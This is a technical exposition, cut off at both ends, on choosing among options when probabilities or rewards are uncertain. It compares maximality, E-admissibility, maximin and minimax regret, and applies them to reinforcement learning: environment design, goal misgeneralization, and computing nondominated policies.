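Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. A maximal option may do at least as well as one rival under one probability distribution, and as well as another rival only under a different distribution. Their criterion limits how far apart these distributions may be. Bet 5 does at least as well as bet 3 only if the probability of heads is at most 35%, and at least as well as bet 2 only if it is at least 41.25%. It passes if the decision maker tolerates a gap of 6.25 percentage points. In the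 six-option example, C passes if the weights on u1 may differ by 4/45, or about 0.09. If the tolerance is zero, only E-admissible options pass.

They also measure how firmly an option is E-admissible by the size of the set of distributions that make it best. In the coin example, bet 3 is best over a range of about 27 percentage points in the probability of heads, bet 2 over 12 and bet 1 over about 3. A slightly lower upper limit on that probability would eliminate bet 1.

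### The choice between maximality and E-admissibility

One advantage of E-admissibility, according to Troffaes, is that randomising can never beat an E-admissible option. Taking bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. That is 0.05 more than bet 5 pays, so perhaps bet 5 should not count as acceptable.

But if the decision maker can randomise, the mix is one of the options, and maximality rules out bet 5 as well. Otherwise, the 2.40 is not available. Bradley therefore sees no reason to count an option's failure in a larger set against it in a smaller one. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixes are available. Levi thinks they usually aren't, and points out that if they always were, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

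Levi's own argument for E-admissibility does not rely on randomising. He compares two decisions in which nothing is known about the probabilities of H1 and H2:

| Option | First decision: H1 | First decision: H2 | Second decision: H1 | Second decision: H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 55 | -45 | 45 | -55 |
| G2 | -45 | 55 | -55 | 45 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first decision, G1 or G2 has an expected value of at least 5 whatever the probabilities are, so R is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. In the second, E-admissibility keeps R because it is best if the probability of H1 is between 45% and 55%. Maximality keeps all three options in both decisions, because no option is better than another under every distribution.

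Levi objects that maximality discards information about the size of utility differences. An option is maximal if it comes first in some ranking that respects the agent's settled preferences, whether or not any permissible utility function gives that ranking. For example, ranking C first, then A, B, F, D and E contradicts no case of strict dominance, but no blend of u1 and u2 puts C first. If C's utilities rose from (4, 7) to (5, 8), C would be best for weights on u1 between 4/9 and 8/15 and so become E-admissible, even though its pairwise relations to A and B would not change.

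Bradley's case for maximality relies on conditions that relate choices from different sets of options. Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy *contraction consistency*, which says that an option that is acceptable in a large set is still acceptable after other options are removed. A diner violates this condition by ordering chicken when the menu has fish, steak and chicken, but switching to steak on hearing that the fish has run out.

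*Union consistency* requires that an option acceptable in each of two sets is also acceptable when the sets are combined. Maximality satisfies it, because if nothing in either set dominates an option, nothing in the combined set does. E-admissibility violates it. C is best under u2 when the only other option is A, and best under u1 when the only other option is B, but it is best under no blend when all three are available. Bradley gives an example with the same pattern, using a coin of unknown bias. One bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, a second does the reverse, and a third option pays nothing. The third option is acceptable against either bet alone but not when both are available.

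Bradley considers this a real drawback and finds few benefits to offset it. E-admissibility is more selective than maximality, but it does not rule out the almost-dominated bet on ten heads in a row, because that bet is still best if the coin can never land heads.

A further condition, which Bradley calls all-or-nothing, requires that if adding new options makes one acceptable option unacceptable, it makes all the other acceptable options unacceptable too. Both criteria violate it, since adding the improved option A+ eliminates A but not B. Neither Bradley nor Levi minds this. The condition makes sense when acceptable options are equally good, but A and B are acceptable for different reasons. For example, a fast car might win against a single rival, while a more manoeuvrable car might win on a crowded track.

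Levi thinks that violating union consistency is reasonable for much the same reason. Choosing C over A does not commit the agent to a weight below 7/15, and choosing C over B does not commit it to a weight above 5/9. An agent with one definite weight, even one it could not identify, would have these commitments. If C were better than A at that weight, B would be better than C, so the agent could not consistently choose C in both pairs. It also could not defend choosing C from all three options, since A or B is better than C at every weight.

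Whether to rule out C seems to depend on what the set represents. If there is a correct weighting that the agent hasn't found, A or B is better than C by at least 0.5 at that weighting, although the agent cannot tell which. If there is no correct weighting because the values involved have no exchange rate, it may be that neither A nor B is better than C. C then looks like a sensible compromise, at least for an agent that cannot randomise. A committee might settle on C for the same reason, though both members would prefer the 0.4–0.6 lottery between A and B if they could agree to hold it.

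### Axioms for the two criteria

A choice function takes any set of options and returns the acceptable ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues looked for axioms that a choice function must satisfy if its acceptable options are exactly those that are best under some member of a set of probability–utility pairs. This is E-admissibility without the convexity requirement. Their axioms include contraction consistency and versions of independence, continuity and dominance. Another requires that deleting unacceptable options does not make other unacceptable options acceptable.

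The most important axiom here is mixing, under which an option that is unacceptable when the agent can randomise is also unacceptable when the agent cannot. Maximality violates it, because maximality rejects C only when mixes of A and B are available. Maximin violates mixing in both examples above, and it also violates independence. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that their axioms are necessary, and they prove a partial converse in which the utility functions may have to vary slightly between states of the world.

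De Bock separates the two criteria more clearly by starting from what it means to reject an option. On this account, an agent that rejects C is convinced that some other available option is better by some positive amount, but it need not know which option or how much better. Moving from C to A changes the utilities by (8, −7), which is a gain if the weight on u1 is above 7/15. Moving from C to B changes them by (−4, 5), which is a gain if that weight is below 5/9. Every weight satisfies at least one of these conditions, so an agent that admits all blends can be sure that at least one of the moves is an improvement.

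A choice function is *Archimedean* in De Bock's sense if it fits this reading of rejection and a few principles about gains, for instance that the sum of two changes for the better is also a change for the better. De Bock then proves three results for an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions:

- An Archimedean choice function that satisfies mixing is E-admissibility for some set of distributions.
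- An Archimedean choice function that is binary, meaning that an option is acceptable exactly when it is acceptable against each rival separately, is maximality for some set of distributions.
- An Archimedean choice function that is both mixing and binary maximises expected utility for a single distribution.

In the example, mixing means that if some lottery between A and B is better than C, then A or B must be better than C. Being binary means that the agent rejects C only if another available option is better. As Levi notes, a choice function is binary exactly when it satisfies both contraction consistency and union consistency, so the condition Bradley defends separates maximality from E-admissibility.

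De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, show that any choice function that meets their basic conditions corresponds to a set of strict preference orders. Both maximality and E-admissibility meet such conditions. According to *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017), maximality is the most conservative choice function that reproduces a given set of pairwise choices, rejecting an option only when those choices require it. An agent that knows only its pairwise preferences therefore has no basis for rejecting more than maximality does. To reject C as well, it needs either the lottery between A and B or a reason to accept mixing.

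De Bock's third result means that maximality and E-admissibility disagree on some finite set of options whenever the agent's set contains more than one distribution. Such an agent has to give up either mixing or union consistency.

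## Picking one option from those that survive

Maximality leaves A, B, C and F in the six-option example, and E-admissibility leaves A and B. An agent that has to act needs a further rule to pick one, such as maximin or minimax regret. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which picks the option whose lowest utility under any function in the set is highest. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret. An option's regret under a function is how far its utility falls short of the best available option's under that function, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

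| Option | Worst case | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| E | -2 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| F | 1 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Both rules pick C, although C is not E-admissible.

Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree. Without B, the best utility under u2 falls from 12 to 7, which C provides. A's largest regret is then 7 and C's is still 8, so minimax regret switches from C to A. This violates contraction consistency, because C was acceptable among all six options but isn't among the remaining five. Maximin still picks C, since an option's worst case doesn't depend on the alternatives.

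If the agent can randomise, maximin picks the fair coin toss between A and B, which is worth 6 under both functions and totally dominates D and F. Minimax regret picks it too. Since the best available utility is 12 under each function, the option with the highest minimum utility also has the lowest maximum regret, which is 6 here.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the same pattern in medical and social policy. Minimax regret gives a definite answer when a treatment is certain to help or certain to harm, but randomises when the sign of the effect is unknown. Suppose the effect is somewhere between −2 and 6. Treating everyone could lead to a regret of up to 2, and treating nobody a regret of up to 6, while treating each person with probability 75% limits the expected regret to 1.5.

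The coin toss guarantees 6 only until the coin lands. If the coin selects A, the agent could get nothing under u2, and under maximin it should switch to C if C is still available. To benefit from randomising, the agent has to stick to the result.

### Dominated options

Minimax regret never picks a strictly dominated option when the utility set is finite. Suppose p strictly dominates q. Under every function, p has the higher utility and so the lower regret. Since there are finitely many functions, p's regret is largest under some function v. Then

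largest regret of p = regret of p under v < regret of q under v ≤ largest regret of q,

so the rule prefers p to q. The same argument with worst cases shows that maximin never picks a strictly dominated option either.

With infinitely many functions, there may be no function v at which p's regret is largest. For example, suppose that p, q and r are worth 1/n, 0 and 1 under the nth function, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under one further function, they are worth 10, 9 and 0. Then p's regret comes arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and q's regret is 1 under every function, so the least upper bound is 1 for both. The rule therefore treats p and q as tied, although p is better than q under every function.

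An option can tie with one that Pareto dominates it, even with only two utility functions. Suppose the agent can also choose an option worth 4 under both u1 and u2. C Pareto dominates it, since C is worth 4 under u1 and 7 under u2. But the new option's regret is 8 under both functions, so its largest regret equals C's, and minimax regret permits either. Its worst case also equals C's, so maximin permits either too.

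One remedy is to remove Pareto-dominated options first. Another is to break ties by the second-largest regret, then the third, and so on. This rule, leximin regret, picks C because 5 is less than 8.

### Fixed weights

An agent can also choose without considering worst cases, by fixing a weight for each utility function and maximising the weighted average. In the example, it chooses A if the weight on u1 is above one half, B if it is below, and either at exactly one half. If both weights are positive, this rule never picks a Pareto-dominated option.

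The difficulty is justifying the weights. Equal weights follow Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. Troffaes objects that any particular choice of weights is arbitrary if the evidence supports only a range. In his coin example, each of three bets is best for some permitted probability of heads.

Averaging and maximin can be seen as two ends of a scale. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on training language models from human feedback, derives the value

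−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward, E averages over the candidates and β is a positive number. With a very large β this is close to the average reward, and with a very small β it is close to the lowest. Applied to the six options with equal weights on u1 and u2, the formula favours C until β reaches about 34, and A and B above that. In the paper, β is not a free choice, because it also sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour.

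### Levi's second stage

As Schervish and colleagues describe Levi's theory, an agent first discards every option that is not E-admissible and only then applies further tests, such as one for security, which compares the options' worst cases. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives a slightly simplified version in which the second test is maximin, which ignores the probabilities.

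Three of Troffaes's coin bets are E-admissible, with lowest payoffs of 0, 0 and 2. This procedure picks bet 3, which has the lowest payoff of 2, whereas maximin applied to all the bets picks bet 5. In the six-option example, A and B tie at 0 in the second stage. If the agent can randomise and its utility set includes the equal blend, every mix of A and B is E-admissible, and the second stage picks the 50-50 mix.

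Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin objected that the procedure is not risk-averse enough. For example, in the first of Levi's two decisions between G1, G2 and R, the agent discards R, which is worth 0 for certain, before considering security, and must then risk losing 45. Gärdenfors proposed instead picking the option with the highest worst-case expected utility from the start.

But that rule can give up a lot under one function for a slightly better worst case. It prefers an option worth 4.1 under both functions to one worth 4 under u1 and 100 under u2. Minimax regret picks the second option, and avoiding such sacrifices is its main attraction for an agent that has a common unit.

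### Avoiding information and seeking it

Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against maximin concerns an agent that may learn something before it chooses. *When Ignorance is Bliss* restates the argument for an agent that must predict one variable after observing another. The agent can either choose a complete strategy in advance or wait for the observation and then apply maximin. The two approaches can lead to different choices, and Seidenfeld showed that an agent that waits may pay not to receive the observation.

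The same thing can happen with a utility set. Suppose the agent can choose C or either of the two closed boxes from Hare's puzzle, without the bonus. Each box has an expected utility of 6 under both functions, so maximin picks a box. If the agent looks inside first, it must choose between A, B and C. The lowest utility is 0 for A and B and 4 for C, so it takes C. Foreseeing this, it would accept any loss of utility below 2 under both functions to keep the boxes closed.

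Minimax regret has a milder form of the problem. An agent that foresees ending up with either a box minus the fee or C would pay up to 0.5. An agent with fixed weights would pay nothing, because it can ignore what it sees and take the box it would have taken anyway.

Seidenfeld regards this as a flaw in applying maximin after each observation. *When Ignorance is Bliss* instead concludes that ignoring information is sometimes sensible for an agent with a set of probabilities. In the box example, the agent could also look and then toss its own coin, provided it kept to the result. So the argument counts mainly against agents that can't commit themselves.

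Minimax regret can help an agent seek information about the utility functions. Dennis and colleagues cite Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, who use it to choose which questions to ask about a user's preferences when a reward function is only partly specified.

Suppose the agent's utility set contains all blends of u1 and u2. C then has the smallest maximum regret, 8. The agent asks the user whether they prefer A or an option worth 4.8 under both functions. If the user prefers A, the weight on u1 is at least 0.4. A's maximum regret is then 2.4, so the agent takes A. If the user prefers the other option, the weight is at most 0.4, and B is best throughout that range. Either answer reduces the maximum regret by at least 5.6, so the question is worth asking if asking it lowers utility by less than that. The user may have no preference to report, in which case the agent still takes C.

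### Minimax regret as a weighted utility

Dennis and colleagues rewrite minimax regret as the maximisation of a weighted utility whose weights may differ from policy to policy. Zhou and Li repeat the construction for sets of reward functions. It has three steps:

1. Choose a number c that lies within the range of every policy that is not weakly totally dominated. In the example, these policies are A, B, C and D, and c can be anything from 4 to 5, say 4.5.
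2. Give each of these policies baseline weights under which its value is exactly c.
3. Change the weight on the function where the policy's regret is largest, so that its value falls below c in proportion to that regret.

With the regret divided by 16, each value is 4.5 minus a sixteenth of the policy's largest regret:

| Policy | Largest regret | Baseline weight on u1 | Final weight on u1 | Value |
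|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 3.75 |
| B | 12 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 3.75 |
| C | 8 | 0.833 | 1 | 4.00 |
| D | 9 | 0.25 | 0.531 | 3.94 |

The policy with the smallest regret now has the highest value. E cannot compete, because no weights give it more than −1.

F needs separate treatment because C dominates it weakly but not totally. F's utility is at most 4 and C's is at least 4, so the only value they can share is 4. If c were 4, C's baseline would already put all its weight on u1, so no change of weights could lower C's value to reflect its regret. If c is higher than 4, F's value cannot be that high.

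The construction also can't discard such policies, because they sometimes tie for the smallest regret. If B were worth 9 instead of 12 under u2, F's regrets would be 8 and 8, and its largest regret would equal C's. Dennis and colleagues put all of such a policy's weight on the function where its regret is largest, choosing the one with the higher utility if several tie. This gives F a value of 4, the same as C's. The values match only if the regrets are divided by exactly 16. With a larger divisor, C would be worth more than 4 and F would wrongly lose to C.

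Zhou and Li's formula has further problems. They multiply the utility under the worst-regret function by

regret / (c − utility under that function)

and the baseline value by 1 minus this fraction, with c equal to the highest worst case, which is 4 here. For A the fraction is 12/4 = 3, so the baseline gets a weight of −2. For C, the policy that minimax regret picks, the formula divides by zero, because C's utility under u1 is also 4. Dennis and colleagues rescale the regrets to avoid weights outside the range from 0 to 1, but their construction also fails for C if c is set to 4.

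The conclusion itself is sound for finitely many policies and functions. The repaired version of Dennis and colleagues' theorem on total domination guarantees that suitable weights exist for any ranking that meets two requirements. Ranking by largest regret meets both. If one policy totally dominates another, it has smaller regret under every function, so its largest regret is also smaller. If it only weakly totally dominates the other, its largest regret is no greater.

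Minimax regret still differs from ordinary expected utility after this rewriting. C wins because A, B, C and D all have different weights. If they shared the same weights, A or B would be better than C, whatever those weights were.

### Tasks with clear success and failure

A theorem by Dennis and colleagues gives a more practical argument for minimax regret. Suppose every result is either a success or a failure, the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either class, and some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. Then minimax regret picks such a policy.

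That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because it differs from the best policy only within a class. A policy that fails in an environment where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap there.

Maximin can go wrong in such a task. In one example, success is worth 75 to 100 and failure −1 to 0. One policy gets 0 in both of two environments, and another gets 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that never succeeds, because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks the other policy, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that never succeeds.

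*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the same problem in training. An adversary that minimises utility can keep choosing scenarios in which every policy gets the worst possible score, so the agent learns nothing. These scenarios are irrelevant under regret, because every policy has zero regret in them.

Dennis and colleagues' other example is a failure of expected value:

| Policy | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Largest regret |
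|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Q1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Q5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only P always succeeds. With equal weights on the environments, P is worth 75 and each of the other five is worth 80. No other weights make P the best, because the other five always average 80, so at least one of them is worth more than P.

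But the example also shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail when the agent randomises. If the agent picks one of Q1 to Q5 at random, its expected utility is 80 in every environment, so its largest regret is 20, less than P's 25. An agent using minimax regret would then choose a policy that fails one time in five over P, which never fails. The theorem does not cover this case, because mixing policies can produce expected utilities that count as neither successes nor failures.

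Zhou and Li prove a similar result for reward functions. They call a candidate function task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. For each aligned function, they define a threshold above which higher scores reliably mean better policies. Let g be the smallest distance, over the aligned functions, between this threshold and the lowest score of any acceptable policy. Any unacceptable policy has a regret of more than g under some aligned function. So if some policy has a regret below g under every candidate, aligned or not, minimax regret picks an acceptable policy. The result compares regrets under different functions, so the functions must share a common unit.

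### When training stalls

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify a weakness in using regret to choose training environments, or levels, in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In one of their examples, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal at either the left or right end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, and gets 1 for guessing right and −1 for guessing wrong. Guessing at random gives a regret of 1, and no policy has lower regret in both cases. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9.

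An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. The agent satisfies minimax regret but may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It happens because minimax regret ranks policies with the same largest regret equally, which is also why C ties with the option worth (4, 4).

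The refinement works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. Each later round does the same for the remaining levels, changing behaviour only in situations where it isn't already fixed, until all levels are covered. The original bound on regret still holds, and no round raises the largest regret on the levels still to be covered.

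Beukman and colleagues tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards are ten times as large. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed as well as the standard method and was always right when it could see the answer. It also did much better on mazes and simulated robots.

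Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have regret that no policy could remove, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. But such regret is normal when the reward function is unknown. In the six-option example, every option has a maximum regret of at least 8. The refinement cannot help there if the agent never observes anything that depends on the reward function, because the same situations arise under every candidate and the first round fixes what the agent does in all of them. Leximin regret, which Beukman and colleagues leave for future work, could still break the ties.

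Later work has mostly looked for better ways to choose levels. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds a preference for levels unlike earlier ones. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that earlier methods may never reach an equilibrium, where neither agent nor adversary can gain by changing its strategy alone. The guarantees hold only if they reach one. In the
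 new method, the adversary adjusts the probabilities of a finite list of levels and gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. The paper proves that training then converges, but only to a point that small changes cannot improve. The method beat earlier ones in two of three environments, in experiments that relaxed some of the proof's assumptions.

Monette and colleagues also extend a different score, learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest for levels it solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability in place of approximations to regret. Learnability avoids levels that teach the agent nothing, but it gives up the protection against bad cases. A level the agent always fails scores zero, even if another policy could solve it. *Improving Regret Approximation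 for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the goal and tries to estimate it better.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for regret. It studies agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese.

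Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that near-optimal average performance allows this mistake if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough in training. With returns between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a share of 1% or less is rare enough. Minimax regret rules the mistake out, because an adversary would keep choosing the levels that separate the goals. If a policy can see which level it is in, the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, so a policy with worst-case regret of at most 0.01 is within 0.01 of optimal on any mixture of the levels.

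In the experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, but did not always find minimax-regret policies. The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. It therefore addresses how to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal from a correct reward function, but not what to do when the reward function itself is in doubt.

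## Computing the surviving policies and learning from sets of rewards

An agent can apply every criterion by hand to six options, but policies are harder because there are so many. A task with 64 states and five actions has 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies alone, which is more than 10⁴⁴.

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a starting distribution, a discount factor γ, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) study a version with imprecise reward, in which a set R of reward functions replaces r. A finite list of linear inequalities defines R. For example, an expert may put bounds on some rewards, and a user's preference for one run over another gives the inequality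 that the first run's return is at least as high as the second's. R is then convex and closed, and they also assume it is bounded.

### Visit frequencies

Let f(s, a) be the discounted number of times that an agent following some policy can expect to take action a in state s. The policy's expected return is

f · r = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions. This is linear in the reward, so a policy's return under a blend of two reward functions is the same blend of its returns under each. A policy's best and worst cases over R therefore always occur at corners of R.

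The frequencies themselves obey a balance condition. An agent visits a state either because the run starts there or because it arrives from somewhere else:

Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a),

where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the sum on the right is over all s and a. These equations are linear too, so the average of two valid sets of frequencies is also valid. It belongs to a policy that randomises in each state, taking action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total for s. Once the agent may randomise, the frequencies of all its policies therefore form a convex set. Since R is also convex, closed and bounded, Walley's theorem applies, and maximality and E-admissibility select the same policies.

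The six-option example is a process with one state and six actions, and each run ends after one step. A policy's visit frequencies are then its probabilities of taking each of the actions A to F, and R contains the blends of u1 and u2.

### A different meaning of "nondominated"

Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. This is E-admissibility, but most decision theorists would expect "nondominated" to mean maximal. The difference is harmless if every randomised policy is available, but it matters if the agent must choose from a fixed list. Among the six options, C is maximal, but under every blend at least one of A and B is better than C, so C is not nondominated in Regan and Boutilier's sense.

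They want these policies because knowing them makes regret easier to calculate. An adversary trying to show that a policy has high regret picks a reward function and compares the policy with the best one for that function. The best one is nondominated by definition, so the agent can ignore dominated policies when it calculates its worst-case regret.

The agent alternates between finding the policy with the lowest regret against the objections raised so far and solving a small linear program for each nondominated policy to look for a stronger objection. In the example, suppose the agent starts with A, which B beats by 12 under u2. Considering only that objection, the agent switches to B, which A beats by 12 under u1. The lowest-regret policy against both objections is a fair coin toss between A and B, with a regret of 6. No blend gives a larger regret, so the calculation stops.

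Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But on random processes with three to seven states, the alternating method was about ten times as fast as Regan and Boutilier's earlier method, which did not use nondominated policies.

### Finding the policies with witnesses

The remaining problem is to find the nondominated policies without listing every policy. Regan and Boutilier adapt an algorithm called Witness, from research on planning with hidden states:

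1. Pick any reward function in R, find the best policy for it and start a list with that policy.
2. Take a policy from the list and consider every way to change its first step, so that it takes action a if the run starts in state s and otherwise behaves as before.
3. For each change, look for a witness, which is a reward function in R under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list.
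4. If there is a witness, find the best policy for it, add that policy to the list and search again.
5. Stop when no change to any policy on the list has a witness.

Step 3 is a linear program. If g is the changed policy's visit frequencies, the program picks r in R and a number δ to

maximise δ, subject to δ ≤ g · r − f′ · r for every f′ on the list.

A positive δ means that r is a witness.

The algorithm cannot stop too early. If a missing policy is better than every listed policy under some reward function r, then the best listed policy under r is not optimal for r. By a standard theorem, some change to its first step improves it under r. The changed policy is better than every listed policy under r, so r is a witness.

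In the six-option example, the algorithm starts from u1, which puts A on the list. Under u2, B is better than A by 12, so u2 is a witness for B and the algorithm adds B. The program for C reaches its maximum at the equal blend, where C is worth 5.5 and A and B are each worth 6, so δ is −0.5 and C has no witness. D, E and F do worse, so the algorithm stops with A and B. It leaves out mixes of A and B, which are also optimal under the equal blend but aren't needed to calculate regret.

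Regan and Boutilier prove that the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of policies found. That number can be very large, and it depends mostly on how many parameters the reward function has. With a reward that depended on two yes-or-no features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.3 and the time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. With 64 states and more reward parameters, the averages over 20 random processes were:

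| Reward parameters | Policies found | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list is often good enough. Suppose that, under every reward function in R, the best listed policy falls short of the best policy overall by at most ε. An agent that uses the partial list underestimates the smallest possible maximum regret by at most ε, and the maximum regret of the policy it chooses exceeds that minimum by at most 2ε. With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours on average, and each later regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds. This suits a system that finds the policies in advance and then questions a user in real time.

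The Witness method does not determine ε, however. Regan and Boutilier's later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gives a method that does. It divides R into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region the shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks the corners, finds the one with the largest shortfall, and adds the best policy for that corner to the list. In the paper's tests, ε fell below 1% of its starting value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

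They also shorten the list as the user answers questions. If the answers show that the weight on u1 is at least 0.6, B is at least 2.4 worse than A under every remaining blend, and the agent can drop B permanently. Checking whether a policy stays on the list often doesn't require a linear program. If the algorithm has stored a reward function under which the policy is optimal, and the answers have not ruled that function out, the policy stays.

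### What each criterion costs

If an agent has a list of n policies, linear programs can test all three criteria. We write f_p for the visit frequencies of policy p.

| Criterion | What the programs find | p is out if | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total domination | lowest and highest f_p · r over R, for each p | its highest value is below the best lowest value | 2n |
| Maximality | lowest (f_q − f_p) · r over R, for each ordered pair | the result is above 0 for some q | n² − n |
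| E-admissibility | largest δ such that some r in R gives (f_p − f_q) · r ≥ δ for every q, for each p | δ is below 0 | n |

Troffaes gives the number of linear programs needed for a set of probability distributions and one utility function. The same counts apply to a set of rewards, because a policy's return is linear in the reward, just as expected utility is linear in the probabilities. For 100 policies, total domination takes 200 programs, maximality takes 9,900 and E-admissibility takes 100, though each E-admissibility program has an extra constraint for every rival policy. Identifying the E-admissible mixes as well can take up to n! programs for n options with the method Troffaes describes, or about 3.6 million for ten options.

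Troffaes recommends total domination as a first filter. It takes little computation and never removes a maximal or E-admissible policy. It also never lets a policy survive that would otherwise be eliminated, because whatever totally dominates a removed policy is better than it under every function and can take its place in later comparisons. If the filter removes 50 of 100 policies, maximality then needs 2,450 programs. Adding the filter's own 200 gives 2,650, compared with 9,900 without the filter.

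The number of programs saved depends on how many options the filter removes. In the six-option example, it removes only E, and the total rises from 30 programs to 32. Weak total domination would also remove F, which is maximal in the strict sense, so it is not a safe filter for that form of maximality.

A filter does not need a genuine common scale. Total domination implies strict dominance wherever the zeros are, so the agent can choose whatever zeros remove the most options. Suppose it sets the zero of each function at C's utility:

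| Option | u1 − 4 | u2 − 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | -7 |
| B | -4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | -1 | -2 |
| E | -6 | -8 |
| F | 0 | -6 |

The highest worst case is now C's, at 0. D and E have best cases below 0, so the filter removes both, and strict dominance can't remove any other option here. The filter also needs only five programs, one for each option's best case relative to C. In general, measuring every policy against one good policy finds all the policies that the good one strictly dominates.

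### Coverage sets

Multi-objective reinforcement learning arrives at much the same sets by starting from a reward that is a vector, with one number for each objective. The weights on the objectives may be unknown when the agent has to plan. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a public transport system that should reduce both travel times and pollution. The cost of pollution depends on the price of pollution credits, which changes constantly. If computing a new plan every day is too slow, the operator can prepare a set of policies that contains an optimal one for any price.

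Such a set is a convex coverage set, meaning that it contains at least one best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. If u1 and u2 are the objectives and the six options are the policies, {A, B} is a convex coverage set. It contains the E-admissible options when the utility set includes all blends, but in general a coverage set may leave out policies that only tie for best.

But the user might not combine the objectives with a weighted sum. Someone who cares only about the lower-scoring objective would give C a score of 4 and A and B a score of 0. If all we know is that more of each objective is better, the planner needs a Pareto coverage set, which here is {A, B, C}, the options that no other option Pareto dominates. Randomising between A and B would make C unnecessary again. Roijers and colleagues note that the best policy for a non-linear combination may have to randomise, which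 is never necessary with a single ordinary reward function.

They also discuss users who cannot state weights, such as a committee whose members disagree. Choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs, so they suggest removing only the policies that are optimal for no weights and showing users the rest. But if the weights are linear and randomising is not allowed, this would hide C from a committee that might have wanted it as a compromise.

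### An adversary that searches for rewards

The Witness method took 22 hours with eight reward parameters, and a neural network that represents a reward function can have thousands or more. Learning systems therefore train one policy and search for the reward functions under which it does badly, instead of listing the surviving policies.

Zhou and Li do this with the reward functions that fit an expert's demonstrations. Their system has three parts: a protagonist, which is the policy they want to train; an antagonist, a second policy that approximates the best achievable result; and the current reward function. Each round of training has four steps:

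1. Both policies act in the environment.
2. The antagonist trains to increase its return under the current reward function.
3. The protagonist does the same, learning from the antagonist's runs as well as its own.
4. The reward function changes to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if it no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

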